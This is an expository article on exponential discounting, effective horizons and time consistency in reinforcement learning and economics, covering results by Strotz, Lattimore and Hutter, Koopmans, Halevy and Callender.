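# Exponential discounting, time consistency and the replacement of finite horizons by limits of discounted reward

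## Rewards over time, discount weights and horizons

Discounting gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones when adding them up. Economists use it to compare consumption at different dates. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, use it to define what an agent should maximise when its lifetime has no fixed end. The usual form is exponential, or geometric, discounting, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. An agent that discounts in this way never has reason to drop a plan merely because time has passed. But for any γ, rewards beyond a certain distance hardly count, and that distance depends on the choice of γ.

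### The agent and its environment

At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The *history* is the complete list of past actions, observations and rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. The *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action.

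Rewards lie between 0 and 1. This loses little generality, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change which policy is best. The exception, which Leike's condition on rescaling covers, is an environment in which the interaction can end early, because adding a constant then changes how bad it is to stop. The sets of actions and observations are finite.

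Most work in reinforcement learning assumes a much narrower kind of environment, a *Markov decision process*, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and the current action. The observation then contains everything relevant about the past and is usually called the state. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a diner who must choose pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. To choose well, the diner needs to remember only last night's dinner. In a general environment, an agent may need to remember more of the past, and it may also face traps, which are mistakes that no later action can recover from.

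A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history, and therefore the expected reward at each future step. The *expected value* of the policy is the sum of these expected rewards, each multiplied by its discount weight. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value. If the discount weights have a finite sum, rewards are bounded, and the sets of actions and observations are finite, then a deterministic optimal policy exists.

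### Why the plain sum fails

Giving every reward the weight 1 works for an agent with a finite life, though it treats a reward on the first day and the same reward on the last as equally good. For an agent with an endless life, it can fail to distinguish better policies from worse ones. A policy that earns 1 at every step is plainly better than one that earns ½ at every step, or one that earns 1 every thousandth step and nothing in between, but all three have an infinite sum of rewards.

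A weighted sum with a finite total of weights repairs this, since no policy can then be worth more than the total. The idea is older than reinforcement learning, and its first purpose was a different one. Paul Samuelson put it forward in 1937 in a paper on how to measure utility. In the notation that Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, takes over from him, a person who receives an income stream x from date 0 to date b maximises

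J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x) e^(−πt) dt,

where U is the satisfaction that income gives at an instant and π is a constant rate of discount. In discrete steps e^(−π) does the work of γ. Samuelson's period ends at b, so he had no infinite sum to tame; he wanted to infer the shape of U from the way people spread their spending over time, and for that he had to bring satisfactions at different dates to a common base. He did not defend the formula as psychology, either. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of this form.

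In reinforcement learning, the reasons for exponential discounting are mostly mathematical. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two: the discounted sum of rewards is finite if the rewards are bounded, and the calculation of values converges. The calculation uses the Bellman equation, under which a policy's value now equals the next expected reward plus γ times the expected value one step later. One can start from any guess at the values and compute the right-hand side to get a better guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which guarantees convergence when γ < 1 but not when γ = 1.

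### The main weightings

An agent may use different weights at different ages, so Lattimore and Hutter give the weight two indices, the age k at which the agent is deciding and the time t at which the reward arrives. Two families matter most. Under a *fixed schedule*, the agent uses one list of weights, attached to calendar times, all its life. Under *delay-based discounting* (called "sliding" in the technical literature), the weight depends only on the delay t − k, so the list shifts forward in time as the agent ages.

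| Weighting | Weight at age k of a reward at time t | What the weight depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Known lifetime m | 1 up to t = m, then 0 | calendar time |
| Moving lookahead H | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | delay |
| Exponential | γ^(t−k) | delay or calendar time |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | delay |
| None | 1 | nothing |

A known lifetime m is the simplest of these and gives stable plans. But Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that m is often unknown, because how long people let a system run tends to depend on how well it performs.

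With moving lookahead, the agent plans at every step for only the next H steps, so the end of the plan moves forward as the agent does. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead work like this. This rule differs from planning for a known lifetime, though it looks like a harmless approximation to a long life, because a reward just outside the H-step window today will be inside it tomorrow, at full weight.

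Exponential discounting can weight rewards by calendar time or by delay. An agent that always gives reward at time t the weight γ^t ranks policies exactly as an agent that, at each time k, uses γ^(t−k), because the two sets of weights differ only by the positive factor γ^k, which cannot change a ranking. Lattimore and Hutter credit the economist Robert Strotz with the result that exponential discounting is the only delay-based rule under which plans never change.

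Economists often use hyperbolic weights to model people because people's choices seem to show more impatience about a short delay starting now than about the same delay a year away. With κ = 1 and delays counted from zero, the weights are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The first step of delay reduces the current weight by half, the second by a third, and the hundredth by only about 1%. These weights have an infinite total, so a constant positive reward has infinite value, as it does without discounting. The standard fix is to raise the denominator to a power β slightly above 1, which makes the total finite and changes little else.

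The plain sum in the last row of the table can be defended. Lattimore and Hutter report an argument by Shane Legg and Hutter that explicit weights are unnecessary, since the environment itself can make late rewards smaller or riskier. If we allow only environments in which the expected reward still to come tends to zero, the plain sum is finite without discounting. This approach is elegant and permits far more complicated preferences about timing than any list of weights does. However, it restricts the environments we can consider, and the agent's designer loses a direct way to set how far ahead the agent looks.

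### The effective horizon

Under exponential discounting no reward ever has the weight zero, so there seems to be no horizon at all. Hutter calls this an illusion. He defines the *effective horizon* as the smallest number of steps after which at most half of the remaining discount weight is left. For exponential discounting the calculation takes two lines. The weights from now on add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The weights from h steps ahead onward add up to γ^h/(1−γ), which is the fraction γ^h of the whole. Setting γ^h = ½ gives

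h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ),

which one rounds up if a whole number of steps is wanted. The agent's age does not appear in the formula. An exponential discounter looks equally far ahead at every point of its life.

The choice of half is a convention. Leike uses an arbitrary fraction ε instead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) does the same and notes that, on a scale where the best possible value is 1, ignoring all rewards beyond the horizon for ε changes a policy's value by at most ε. The table gives the number of steps needed to cover half of the weight and 99 per cent of it.

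| γ | Steps to half the weight | Steps to 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

An agent with γ = 0.95 values a reward of 1 a hundred steps away at about 0.006, so it would prefer an immediate reward of 0.01. Even with γ = 0.999, a robot that takes one step per second gives a reward twelve minutes away less than half the weight of an immediate one. Hutter objects that for every effective horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. A horizon of five steps, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but far too short for chess.

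With a known lifetime, the effective horizon is about half the time remaining, so it shrinks as the end approaches. With moving lookahead, it stays at about H/2. Any delay-based rule whose weights have a finite total gives a constant horizon, because the agent applies the same weights at every age. Plain hyperbolic weighting and no weighting have no effective horizon in this sense, because the total weight is infinite and so is half of it.

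### Discounting as a chance of survival

γ can be interpreted as a survival probability instead of a preference for early rewards. Suppose the agent dies after each step with probability 1 − γ and collects nothing afterwards. It then survives to receive a reward t steps away with probability γ^t, so its expected undiscounted reward equals the discounted sum. Its expected lifetime is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The effective horizon is roughly the median lifetime, the number of steps the agent has an even chance of surviving.

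Risk of this kind can also come from the environment, in addition to the weights. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. One yields a reward of 1 at every step. The other yields 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability ½ before the reward arrives. The weights are ½, ¼, ⅛, …. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, as if the agent had multiplied its discount factor of ½ by another ½ to account for the risk.

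If an agent faces a real and constant hazard, one can in principle measure γ. The survival interpretation gives no particular value of γ for an agent with no known hazard, and it does not fit a hazard that changes with age.

### Average reward and normalised value

An alternative without discount weights is the *average reward*, the limit of the mean reward over the first n steps as n grows without bound. This limit may not exist, and when it does, the rewards in any finite number of steps don't affect it. For example, an agent that earns 0 for a million steps and 1 at every step after that has an average reward of 1, the same as an agent that earns 1 from the start.

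To compare discounted sums with averages one has to put them on the same scale. A constant reward of 1 has the discounted sum 1/(1−γ), which is 20 for one choice of γ and 1,000 for another. Multiplying by 1−γ removes the difference. The result is the *normalised discounted value*,

V = (1−γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

and under it a constant reward of c has the value c whatever γ is. For a given γ the ranking of policies stays the same.

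Discounted value and average reward are closely related. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses the survival reading of γ in a proof, where the process returns to its starting point with probability 1−γ at each step. This splits the agent's infinite run into episodes of expected length 1/(1−γ). Each episode has an expected reward equal to the discounted sum, so the average reward over the whole run is the normalised discounted value of the original problem. Without resets the two can differ. In one of Hutter's examples, the rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the average is ½. The normalised discounted value is 1/(1+γ) just before a 1 and γ/(1+γ) just before a 0, or about 0.513 and 0.487 for γ = 0.95. Both approach ½ as γ approaches one. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) relies on a general version of this result, in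 which the best normalised discounted values converge to the best average reward for the decision processes it treats.

### An agent for every environment

A designer who knows the task can choose γ to suit it, such as a high value for chess and a lower one for noughts and crosses, but a *universal agent* is meant to act well in any computable environment, so there is no single task to guide the choice. The standard example is Hutter's AIXI. It starts with a probability for every computable environment, exponentially higher for simpler ones, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it. It updates these probabilities as it receives observations, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward over the whole mixture of environments. No computer can run AIXI, but it is used as a theoretical model of a very capable agent.

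Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "nearly parameter-free" description of general intelligence. The discount weights are among the remaining parameters, since the definition accepts any list of weights with a finite total and different lists give different agents. It would be odd for an agent meant for all environments to all but ignore everything beyond the next 5,000 steps because of an arbitrary choice of 0.999 as the discount factor. But an arbitrary change to the weights may leave the agent unable to stick to a plan. Two questions therefore recur throughout the theory: which weights keep an agent's plans stable as it ages, and can the horizon be removed without losing that stability or the ability to tell good policies from bad ones?

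## Why exponential discounting is the only time-consistent rule of its kind

For the agents described above, a plan is a policy, so it already specifies what to do in response to any news. A traveller who turns back because the bridge is down has not changed her plan if the plan included turning back in that case. Time consistency concerns changes of plan that news does not explain. An agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, a plan that is best by its earlier weights is still best by its later weights.

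Lattimore and Hutter state this as a condition on optimal policies. For any two ages j and k, and any history that reaches at least as far as both, the policy that is optimal by the weights of age j must choose the same action as the policy that is optimal by the weights of age k. When several policies tie for best, whether the condition holds can depend on which of them the agent picks. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), a longer version of the same work, avoids this problem by requiring the sets of optimal policies to be identical. The proofs below use this second definition.

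### A preference that reverses

Suppose an agent divides every reward by 1 + n, where n is the delay in days. On day 0 it faces a choice between 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31 days. It values the 100 at 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and the 110 at 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so it plans to wait for the 110. On day 30 the 100 is available at once and the 110 tomorrow. Their values are now 100 and 55, and the agent takes the 100. It has learned nothing in the meantime. (These rewards are larger than 1, but dividing both by 110 would change nothing.)

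With n days to go before the smaller reward, the agent compares 100/(1+n) with 110/(2+n), which both equal 10 at n = 9. So the agent prefers the 110 through day 20, is indifferent on day 21, and prefers the 100 from day 22. An exponential discounter compares 100γ^n with 110γ^(n+1). The factor γ^n cancels, so this agent prefers the 110 whenever γ is above 100/110 ≈ 0.909, however far away the rewards are.

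A reversal can also make an agent abandon a plan partway through. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit of having exercised is 30, received one step after that. With the same hyperbolic weights, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Going home is worth 0, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home.

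### The proof for weights that depend on delay

Write wₖ(t) for the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. Consider an environment with only one decision, in which the agent chooses between a reward of a at time s and a reward of b at a later time t. All other rewards are zero. If the weights are positive, an agent of age k prefers the earlier reward when

a/b > wₖ(t)/wₖ(s).

The ratio on the right is the amount of reward at time s that the agent values as much as 1 unit at time t.

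Suppose this rate is 0.6 at one age and 0.8 at a later age, when the agent still has the decision to make, and let a = 0.7 and b = 1. At the younger age the agent plans to take the earlier reward, because 0.7 is more than 0.6, but at the older age it prefers the later one, because 0.7 is less than 0.8. If the two rates differ at all, some pair of rewards produces this kind of reversal. An agent that is consistent in every environment must therefore have the same exchange rate between two given dates at every age, as long as neither date has passed.

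Now let the weights depend only on delay, so that wₖ(t) = d(t−k). Take two neighbouring times, s and s+1. At age k the exchange rate between them is d(s+1−k)/d(s−k). Each step of ageing brings both times one step closer, but the rate has to stay the same. With n for the delay s − k, this gives

d(n+1)/d(n) = d(n)/d(n−1) = … = d(1)/d(0).

If the common ratio is γ, then d(1) = γd(0), d(2) = γd(1) = γ²d(0), and in general d(n) = γ^n d(0). Because the constant d(0) multiplies every weight, it cannot affect a ranking, so the agent is an exponential discounter.

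The hyperbolic agent is time-inconsistent because its one-step ratios rise from ½ to ⅔ to ¾ and so on, towards 1. At a delay of nine days the ratio is 10/11, which equals 100/110, so the agent was indifferent on day 21.

### Strotz's version

Strotz (1955) had already reached this result in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He worked in continuous time and considered a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume between date 0 and date T. Under the best plan, the discount weight multiplied by the extra satisfaction from consuming slightly more is the same at every date. If this product were higher at one date than at the others, moving a little consumption to that date would improve the plan. The extra satisfaction must therefore rise at the same percentage rate at which the discount weight falls.

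When the person reconsiders at date τ, every remaining date is closer by τ. The old plan is still best only if the weight falls at the same percentage rate at the shorter delay as at the longer one. This holds for every τ only if the rate is constant, which makes the weight k^t for some constant k. Strotz called this "the harmony case". He also explained without calculus that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

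Strotz allowed calendar dates to matter. A person may care more about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason does not grow or fade as the day approaches. In the notation above, such a person has weights λ(t−k)·v(t), where v(t) is the weight he gives to the date itself. As long as v is positive, it cancels when one compares the exchange rates at two ages, because it is the same at both, so λ must still be exponential. But v can be any positive list of numbers, so the combined weights need not look exponential, which suggests that consistency permits more than one shape of weights.

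### Weights that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter drop the requirement that weights depend on delay and let the agent use a different list of weights at every age. Their Theorem 13 states exactly which agents are time-consistent: those for which, at each age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

wₖ(t) = αₖ w₁(t) for all t ≥ k.

The later weights are the earlier weights multiplied by a constant. Strotz had already noted that consistent planning requires old and new weights to be positive multiples of each other, but he applied the condition only to weights that shift with the present date.

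Rescaled weights give consistency. At age k, the value of a policy from then on is the sum, over all t ≥ k, of the expected reward at time t multiplied by wₖ(t). Rewards from before age k play no part, because no choice can now affect them. If wₖ(t) = αₖw₁(t) with αₖ > 0, the sum is αₖ times its value under the weights of age 1. Multiplying by a positive factor does not change which policies have the highest value, so the same policies are optimal under both sets of weights. Since this holds for every k, the same choices are optimal at any two ages for the steps that lie ahead of both.

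Conversely, suppose the agent is consistent. Then the same future times must have weight zero at ages 1 and k. Otherwise, suppose the agent gives time t a positive weight at age 1 and zero weight at age k, and must choose at step k between a reward of 1 at time t and no reward. Only taking the reward is optimal under the age 1 weights, while both options are optimal under the age k weights. The sets of optimal policies differ, which contradicts consistency. The same argument works with the ages exchanged.

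That leaves the times with positive weight at both ages, and here the argument about exchange rates applies again. If wₖ(t)/wₖ(s) were different from w₁(t)/w₁(s), one could pick a number r strictly between them and offer either r at time s or 1 at time t. One age would choose the earlier reward and the other age the later one. If r is greater than 1, which can happen when weights rise over time, dividing both offers by r keeps the rewards between 0 and 1. So the two ratios must be equal, and rearranging them gives

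wₖ(t)/w₁(t) = wₖ(s)/w₁(s).

The new weight divided by the old one equals the same number, αₖ, at every time. If all the remaining weights are zero, any αₖ works.

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. With delay-based weights, w₂(t+1) = w₁(t), because the delay is t − 1 in both cases. By the theorem, w₂(t+1) = α₂w₁(t+1). Hence w₁(t+1) = w₁(t)/α₂, so each weight is the previous one multiplied by γ = 1/α₂. The 2011 paper prints α₁ instead of α₂, which would allow only γ = 1, because α₁ relates the first list of weights to itself and must equal 1. Lattimore and Hutter correct the index in the longer version.

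The theorem also permits weights that are not exponential. Any list of numbers, such as 1, 0.2, 0.9, 0, 0.4 and then zeros, gives a consistent agent if each number stays attached to the same calendar day for the agent's whole life, because every αₖ is then 1. Suppose the agent from the first example attaches its weights 1/(1+t) to calendar days counted from day 0. On day 30 it still compares 3.23 with 3.44, and it waits for the 110. This agent and the hyperbolic one have identical weights on day 0, and their later choices differ only because the hyperbolic agent moves its list forward each day.

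The table applies the condition to the usual weightings and to a power schedule, whose effective horizon grows with the agent's age (*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, 2017).

| Weighting | Exchange rate between t and t+1, seen from age k | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ | yes |
| Known lifetime m | 1 before time m, 0 at time m | yes |
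| Power schedule t^(−β) | (t/(t+1))^β | yes |
| None | 1 | yes, where the sum is finite |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | (1+t−k)/(2+t−k) | no |
| Moving lookahead, H ≥ 2 | 1 inside the window, 0 at its edge, which moves with k | no |

Weights that change with age are usually inconsistent. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) tests a method for agents with the weights 1/(1 + κₖ(t−k)), where the degree of impatience κₖ varies with the age k, and treats this variation as a source of inconsistency. But the weights are consistent if κₖ = 1/(c+k) for some positive constant c, because the weight is then (c+k)/(c+t), which is the fixed schedule 1/(c+t) multiplied by a factor that does not depend on t. With c = 1, the agent has κ = 1 on day 0 and κ = 1/31 on day 30. On day 30 it values tomorrow's 110 at about 106.6, so it sticks to the plan. Lattimore and Hutter let weights change with age because children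 plan a few months ahead while adults think about retirement. An agent can grow more patient in this way and still keep to its plans, provided its patience grows at the right rate.

### What the theorem assumes

The value of a policy has to be a weighted sum of expected rewards. This requirement excludes preferences about the overall shape of a life, since two reward sequences with the same weighted total count as equally good even if one is steady and the other fluctuates. It also excludes aversion to risk in the total, which *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) studies by letting agents maximise a utility of the whole discounted return. The reward may still depend on the entire history, so this requirement allows for the diner who tires of pizza.

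Average reward is not a weighted sum either, and Skalse and Abate describe it as an alternative to discounting rather than a form of it. Rewards in any finite number of steps do not affect the average, so an agent that maximises average reward ranks the ways to continue the same at every time and never has reason to revise a plan merely because time has passed. The theorem therefore does not imply that every agent is either an exponential discounter or inconsistent.

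The claim that only exponential discounting is time-consistent also assumes that weights depend on delay alone. This rules out deadlines, birthdays and agents whose patience changes as they grow older. Without this assumption, any fixed schedule of weights would be allowed. Exponential schedules are the only fixed schedules that satisfy it.

Finally, the agent's preferences at different ages have to agree in all environments. A hyperbolic discounter does not reverse every choice. With weights 1/(1+n), its one-step exchange rate is never below ½, so an agent choosing between 100 on one day and 250 on the next will prefer to wait at any age. If it only met choices this lopsided, it would keep all its plans. The proof uses only very simple environments, with one decision, two possible rewards and no chance events, so removing randomness from the world would not make hyperbolic discounting consistent,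 but ruling out close trade-offs between dates would.

### Stationarity and time invariance

Writers on discounting often use "time consistency" for a different property. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties of a person's preferences between dated payments. *Stationarity* means that delaying both payments equally does not change which one the person prefers, when both comparisons are made on the same day. *Time invariance* means that the person judges payments by their distance from the present in the same way every day. *Time consistency* means that the person's ranking of two payments with given dates does not change with the day of judgement.

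For the choice between 100 and 110 a day later, each property requires two answers to match.

| Property | Answers that must match |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | On day 0, about payments on days 0 and 1; on day 0, about payments on days 30 and 31 |
| Time invariance | On day 0, about payments on days 0 and 1; on day 30, about payments on days 30 and 31 |
| Time consistency | On day 0, about payments on days 30 and 31; on day 30, about payments on days 30 and 31 |

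This table has only three different answers. If any two of the properties hold, all three answers are the same, so the remaining property holds too. Halevy's general proof uses the same substitution for arbitrary amounts and dates.

Weights that depend only on delay are time-invariant by definition, so for them consistency implies stationarity. Stationarity in turn makes the one-step ratio d(n+1)/d(n) constant. Without time invariance, neither consistency nor stationarity implies the other.

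| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, one γ for life | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic by delay | no | yes | no |
| Non-exponential fixed schedule | no | no | yes |
| Exponential, γ changes with age | yes | no | no |

Exponential discounting is time-consistent only if γ stays the same, as the last row shows. On day 0, an agent with γ = 0.95 plans to wait for the 110, which at that γ would be worth 104.5 on day 30, when the 100 is due. If γ has fallen to 0.90 by then, the agent values the 110 at only 99 and takes the 100. It changes its plan even though its weights are exponential at every age.

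In 2017 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gave an example of preferences that are time-consistent but not stationary. A person wants wine on day 10 in particular, so moving the wine to another day changes how much she wants it. But she and her later self never disagree about whether wine on day 10 would be good.

Technical work also contains this confusion. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on training robots, derives exponential weights from what it calls "time-consistency (or memorylessness)". Its premise is that an extra delay reduces a weight by the same proportion however much delay has already accumulated, or D(t+s) = D(t)D(s). The only continuous solutions with weights between 0 and 1 have the form e^(−λt), with λ at least zero. The derivation is correct, but its premise concerns a single list of weights and not whether a later self might disagree, so it amounts to stationarity, which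 the economist Tjalling Koopmans had made an axiom in 1960.

Lattimore and Hutter's own examples differ on the same point. In 2011 they describe people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but reverse this preference a month later, which is time-inconsistent. In 2013 they describe people who prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. A person can hold both of these 2013 preferences at the same time. Together they violate stationarity, but they imply a later change of mind only if the person's preferences are also time-invariant.

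Halevy tested that assumption on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between $100 and various amounts a week later, to find the smallest amount for which they would wait. They did this once for $100 immediately and once for $100 in four weeks. Four weeks later they faced the second choice again, with the $100 now immediate. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 56 were time-consistent, and 15 of those were not stationary. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 were stationary, meaning they had shown the same patience about the present and about four weeks ahead, but they later changed their minds. Only 12 of the 61 were time-invariant but not stationary, as a hyperbolic discounter would be. A second experiment with 59 students gave similar results. A shortage of cash may explain part of the change, since about a third of the students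 whose preferences varied over time had refused every offer to wait in at least one set of choices. The payments were small and the delays short, so the results are weak evidence about plans over a lifetime, but they do show that one cannot infer inconsistency from choices made on a single day.

Millner (2018) argues that collective choice can be time-consistent if it need not also be time-invariant. Suppose two people have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and the group adds their discount weights for each year. The totals are 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854, with one-step ratios of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81. Because these ratios change, a group that restarts the list every year will revise its plans. The group can avoid this by fixing each total to a calendar year, but the more patient member's preferences will then count for more as the years pass.

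Exponential discounting can follow from a weaker assumption than perfect stationarity. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) gives a case in which the amount that compensates a person for a delay may depend on the starting date, within a margin that narrows for payments further in the future. If the weights decrease strictly towards zero, they must still be exactly γ^t.

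### The two ends of the range

The argument about exchange rates does not require γ to be less than 1. With γ = 1 every weight is 1, the exchange rate between any two dates is 1 at every age, and the condition of Theorem 13 holds with αₖ = 1. The undiscounted sum is therefore consistent wherever it can rank policies. That includes the environments with vanishing future reward to which Lattimore and Hutter restrict it, and those in most of Skalse and Abate's results, where every run ends after a limited number of steps. In other environments the agent may have no ranking to reverse, which is a different defect from inconsistency. With γ above 1 the weights grow, but the exchange rate between any two dates is still the same at every age. Such weights are usable over a finite life, but Lattimore and Hutter exclude them by requiring all weights to lie between 0 and 1.

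An agent at the other end values only the present step, so d(0) = 1 and all other weights are zero. This rule is not consistent under Skalse and Abate's definition, which requires that a strict preference between two reward sequences remain strict when both sequences move further into the future. The agent strictly prefers 1 now to 0 now, but is indifferent between 1 tomorrow and 0 tomorrow. Skalse and Abate nevertheless include this case, as γ = 0, in their statement that exactly the exponential rules are consistent.

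Moving lookahead over one step also fails the condition in Theorem 13. At age 1 the agent gives weight 0 to a reward at time 2, and at age 2 it gives that reward weight 1, which is not a multiple of 0. At age 1 every plan for time 2 is therefore optimal, including one that throws the reward away, but at age 2 that plan is no longer optimal. The agent never reverses a strict preference, because it has strict preferences only about the current reward, which is past by the next step. Whether it is consistent therefore depends on how one treats ties. Moving lookahead over two steps does reverse a strict preference. At age 1 the agent strictly prefers ½ at time 2 to 1 at time 3, because time 3 lies outside its window. At age 2 it gives both rewards full weight and strictly prefers the 1.

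## Whether time consistency makes exponential discounting rationally required

Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson brought exponential discounting into economics, but neither recommended it. Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". Samuelson wrote in 1937 that the idea of drawing ethical judgments of policy from such mathematics deserved "the impatience of modern economists". Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, traces how the formula became a norm anyway. After Strotz's proof, economists came to think that a rational person discounts exponentially, and psychologists began to treat other patterns as errors to be explained.

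The argument from Strotz's result to this norm rests on four claims:

- An agent with inconsistent weights will, in some environment, abandon its plan without having learned anything new.
- An agent that does this can end up worse off by its own standards.
- It is irrational to be open to a loss of this kind.
- A rational agent's weights depend only on delay.

If all four claims are true, the proof about exchange rates rules out all weights except exponential ones. The claim about abandoned plans follows from the definition of time consistency, but the other three need a defence.

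### Losses and changes of mind

A trader can use a preference reversal to make an agent lose money. Suppose the agent that divides a reward n days away by 1 + n holds a promise of 100 on day 30. On day 0 the trader offers to replace this with 110 on day 31, for an immediate fee of 0.2. The agent accepts, because the exchange is worth 3.44 − 3.23 = 0.21 to it. On day 30 the trader offers 100 at once in return for the 110 due the next day, for a fee of 44. The agent accepts again, because 56 now is worth more to it than 55. It ends up with the 100 it was originally promised, minus 44.2 in fees.

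Callender doubts that this makes the agent irrational. The trader has to know that the agent will change its mind and at what prices. The agent may also have good reason to think it will never meet such a trader. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* compares someone who discounts by 5% at every step with someone who discounts by 4.99% at one step and 5% at all the others. Only a trader waiting for that one step could exploit the difference.

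However, an agent can lose money even when no trader exploits it, as the gym member in the previous section does when she pays for a membership and never uses it. The 4.99% example does show that the problem comes in degrees. An agent whose weights are almost exponential will reverse only very close choices, and will lose little by it. So the argument from losses gives an agent a reason to avoid large departures from consistency, but it doesn't show that its weights must be exactly exponential. Consistency also doesn't protect an agent from ruin, since an exponential discounter with a very low γ may plan to spend everything this weekend and then do so.

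People also change their minds for good reasons. If someone buys a bright orange car because he preferred that colour ten years ago, Callender thinks we would find him strange rather than rational. One reply is that only deeper preferences have to stay constant, such as a preference for whichever flavour of ice cream one currently enjoys most. Callender objects that one could then find a constant preference behind any change, so no experiment could show that a person is irrational. He accepts that consistency is a reasonable demand when little about the person will change, as when setting an alarm for the next morning, but he thinks such cases are rare.

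This objection is strong against the way psychologists use the standard. It is weaker against a standard for agents with a given reward function, because the reward can depend on the whole history and so can already reflect changes in taste. A change of taste is therefore no reason to shift the weights on those rewards as the agent ages.

### Koopmans' axioms

One can also defend exponential discounting without mentioning losses, by deriving it from conditions on preferences at a single date. Koopmans gave the first derivation of this kind in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). He considered endless programmes of consumption (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), with no chance events, and made five assumptions:

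1. *Continuity*: a utility function represents the preferences, and small changes to a programme change its utility only slightly.
2. *Sensitivity*: changing consumption in the first period alone can make a programme better or worse.
3. *Independence of present and future*: the ranking of two options for the first period does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of two continuations does not depend on the first period.
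4. *Stationarity*: if two programmes have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change their ranking.
5. *Extreme programmes*: there is a best programme and a worst one.

From these assumptions he obtained a recursive formula,

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)),

where V increases in both arguments. This is more general than exponential discounting, because the weight on the future can vary with how much one consumes now. To exclude this, Koopmans added a stronger independence condition, that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later ones. Utility is then a sum, u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …, with a separate function for each period.

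Stationarity implies that u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + … ranks continuations the same way as u₁(x₂) + u₂(x₃) + …. Two such sums can agree on every ranking only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So u₂ = γu₁, u₃ = γu₂ = γ²u₁, and so on. The factor γ must be below 1, since otherwise some endless programmes would have no finite utility.

Since a violation of stationarity is not a change of mind, the axiom has to be appealing in its own right, and Callender thinks it is not. Suppose someone never wants fish twice in a row, and prefers the sequence of meals (fish, vegetables, fish) to (vegetables, fish, vegetables). If an extra meal of fish is added to the start of both sequences, her preference may reverse, which seems reasonable. But her ranking of the later meals then depends on the first one, which already violates Koopmans' independence assumption. Hyperbolic discounting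 of separate meals would have the same problem, and a reward that depends on the previous meal would solve it for both exponential and hyperbolic discounting.

### An argument from temporal neutrality

In a later paper, *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender (2023) offers a better reason to accept stationarity. The argument starts from the view, held by Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, that the time at which something good happens does not matter in itself. Callender points out that one can locate an event by its relation to the present or by its date. If it makes no difference where the present lies, a person's preferences should be time-consistent, and if dates make no difference, the preferences should also be time-invariant. By Halevy's result, these two properties together imply stationarity, which gives exponential discounting when combined with the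 usual axioms about utility.

This argument also gives a reason, which Strotz's argument lacked, why weights should depend only on delay. But dates matter to people because of birthdays, wars and old age. Callender argued in 2021 that one cannot separate such things from time itself. If we moved every event in the world forward by a year, including everyone's birth and death, we would only be renaming the years. We learn little about how to discount in a world where people age from a preference that stays the same under this change. In 2023 he answered this objection by following the philosopher Katie Steele, who would count the date as part of the outcome. Champagne on one's birthday is then a different good from champagne the day after, and has a different utility.

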